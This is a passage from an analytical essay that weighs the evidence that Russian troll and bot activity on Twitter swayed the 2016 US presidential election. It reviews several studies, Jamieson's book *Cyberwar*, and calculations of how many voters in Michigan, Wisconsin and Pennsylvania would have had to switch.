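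*The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) defends the study, arguing that retweets predicted the polls and the trolls' own tweets did not because the trolls had an effect only when Americans fell for their messages. But the IRA decided how much it tweeted, while the number of retweets depended on how many Americans were in the mood to share pro-Trump messages. If the trolls were driving the polls, one would expect their own tweets to have some predictive power too. Since only the retweets did, it is more likely that a common cause moved both the retweets and the polls.

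The Washington Post's *No, Russian Twitter trolls didn’t demonstrably push Trump’s poll numbers higher* (2019) raises problems with the data:

- The researchers seem to have averaged every available poll, including many from one series that consistently overstated Trump's support. Their figure for him peaks at about 44% in the week of 14 July, when FiveThirtyEight's weighted average never had him above 38.3%.
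- Trump's polls were almost as high in late 2015, when the trolls were getting very few retweets.
- Many popular IRA tweets had little to do with Trump. The most retweeted one before the election, with 97,498 retweets, came from a troll posing as a liberal black woman. At one point per 25,000 retweets, it would have been worth almost four points to Trump.

The Post also calls the correlation weak, because retweets account for only 27% of the variation in Trump's polls. This objection seems minor to me. For a real effect, 27% would be a respectable figure, and even 90% would not rule out a common cause of both the retweets and the polls.

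### Days when the trolls were on holiday

One way around this problem is to find something that changes the amount of trolling but has nothing to do with American politics. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* uses Russian public holidays, when English-language trolling fell by 35% and the betting markets' odds of a Democratic victory were at their highest.

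This design is cleverer than comparing retweets with polls, because Russia's calendar doesn't depend on Trump's popularity. However, the betting data starts in November 2014 and the study uses seven holidays a year, so the result is based on about 15 days. American news can fall on the same days by chance, as when the 2016 Michigan primaries were held on International Women's Day.

The odds also measure what gamblers expected, not how anyone voted. If they rose on a holiday and fell back afterwards, the most likely explanation is a brief change in gamblers' mood. It seems implausible that many voters abandoned Trump for a day because the trolls were off work. Like Ruck's study, this one covers trolls rather than bots.

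### Kathleen Hall Jamieson's argument

The best-known case for a decisive Russian effect is Kathleen Hall Jamieson's book *Cyberwar* (2018). Jamieson, who studies political communication at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Russia probably helped elect Trump. According to the Social Science Research Council, the book draws on the trolls' posts, polling data, press coverage of hacked material and half a century of research on how media affect people.

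The Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jamieson's own institute, summarises the argument in two parts. The first is that trolls used social media to help Trump. The second is that Russian hackers stole Democrats' emails and passed them to WikiLeaks, which changed what the American press was writing about.

The argument about trolls relies mainly on how close the race was. Ruck, who takes the argument seriously, adds that 13% of voters decided in the last week of the campaign, when the trolls were especially active, and that most of them chose Trump. But the FBI had announced new inquiries into Clinton's emails on 28 October, which gave late deciders another obvious reason to turn against her.

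The argument in *Cyberwar* about hacking has more support. Journalists quoted the stolen emails for weeks, and the moderators of two presidential debates asked about them, so tens of millions of people heard about them. The Abbey's bookshop page for the book lists three appendices, on how opinions of the candidates changed in October, how watching the second and third debates affected those opinions, and how the changes related to voting intentions. These appendices are relevant to the effect of the emails, but not to the effect of anything that trolls or bots posted.

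The Washington Post considers it clear that the stolen emails had some influence, but finds very little evidence that the social media campaign did. It reports that only about 1,000 people saw the Russian Facebook advertisements aimed at Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

Other critics doubt that any campaign event mattered much. New York Journal of Books' *Cyberwar* describes the view that "fundamentals", such as the state of the economy, largely settle elections. In this view, the leaked emails, the recording of Trump boasting about groping women, Clinton's larger budget and the Russian campaign together moved the popular vote by only about a third of a percentage point. That figure is less convincing than it sounds because it is a net change. Two events that each moved the vote by three points in opposite directions would cancel out.

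Jamieson's case also shows that a small effect can be "decisive" in a close election. If a shift of less than one point would have changed the winner, Russian hacking may have been decisive, but so may the FBI's announcement, Clinton's choice of where to campaign and many other things. The argument does not show that bots were decisive, because neither part of it involves them, except perhaps as one of many ways links to the emails spread.

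### How many people bots would have had to persuade

In 2016, Trump won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, the three states Clinton needed, by a combined 77,744 votes. Each voter who switched from Trump to Clinton would have narrowed that margin by two, so about 38,900 switches, split among the three states in proportion to Trump's margins, would have given Clinton the presidency.

Suppose that 10% of voters in these states saw material spread by bots. The official results then give the following:

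| | Trump's margin | Switches needed | Total votes | Share of exposed voters who must switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 10,704 | 5,353 | 4.80 million | 1.1% |
| Wisconsin | 22,748 | 11,375 | 2.98 million | 3.8% |
| Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 22,147 | 6.17 million | 3.6% |
| All three | 77,744 | 38,875 | 13.94 million | 2.8% |

The 2.8% in the bottom row is enough only if bots were most persuasive in the decisive states. If they were equally persuasive everywhere, they would have had to win over 3.8% of the exposed voters, because otherwise Clinton would still have carried Wisconsin.

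These are also net figures for everyone exposed, including people who were going to vote for Trump anyway. If half of the exposed voters in Wisconsin would otherwise have chosen Clinton, about 7.6% of them would have had to switch. The true share was probably higher, because the Russian trolls' audience leaned heavily Republican and the bots' audience may have too.

Field experiments on campaigning suggest that changing people's votes is difficult. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) combined 40 earlier experiments on methods such as leaflets, phone calls and home visits, then ran nine more. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. They found two exceptions. Contact long before election day had an effect, but it faded. Campaigns also changed votes when a candidate held unusually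 unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters.

None of these experiments involved bots. A person may also see hundreds of bot tweets over a campaign but get only one visit from a canvasser, and may not recognise the tweets as campaigning. Sustained exposure to a news source can change votes. Gorodnichenko and colleagues cite research in which Republicans gained votes in places where Fox News became available. But watching a television channel for hours is very different from seeing scattered tweets, and the panel study of exposure to the IRA's tweets found no measurable effect on votes.

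The 10% figure is a generous guess. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so bots would have had to reach roughly half of them. If bots reached 2% of voters, about 19% of the exposed voters in Wisconsin would have had to switch their votes to change the result there.

Bots could also have affected whether people voted at all. Federal Times' *How Twitter bots affected the US presidential campaign* suggests that people who see a flood of artificial support for a candidate may decide that the result is settled and stay at home. This is possible, but to change the result, about 77,700 Clinton supporters would have had to stay at home, twice the number who would have had to switch to Clinton's opponent. The same tweets might also have persuaded some Trump supporters that he didn't need their votes.
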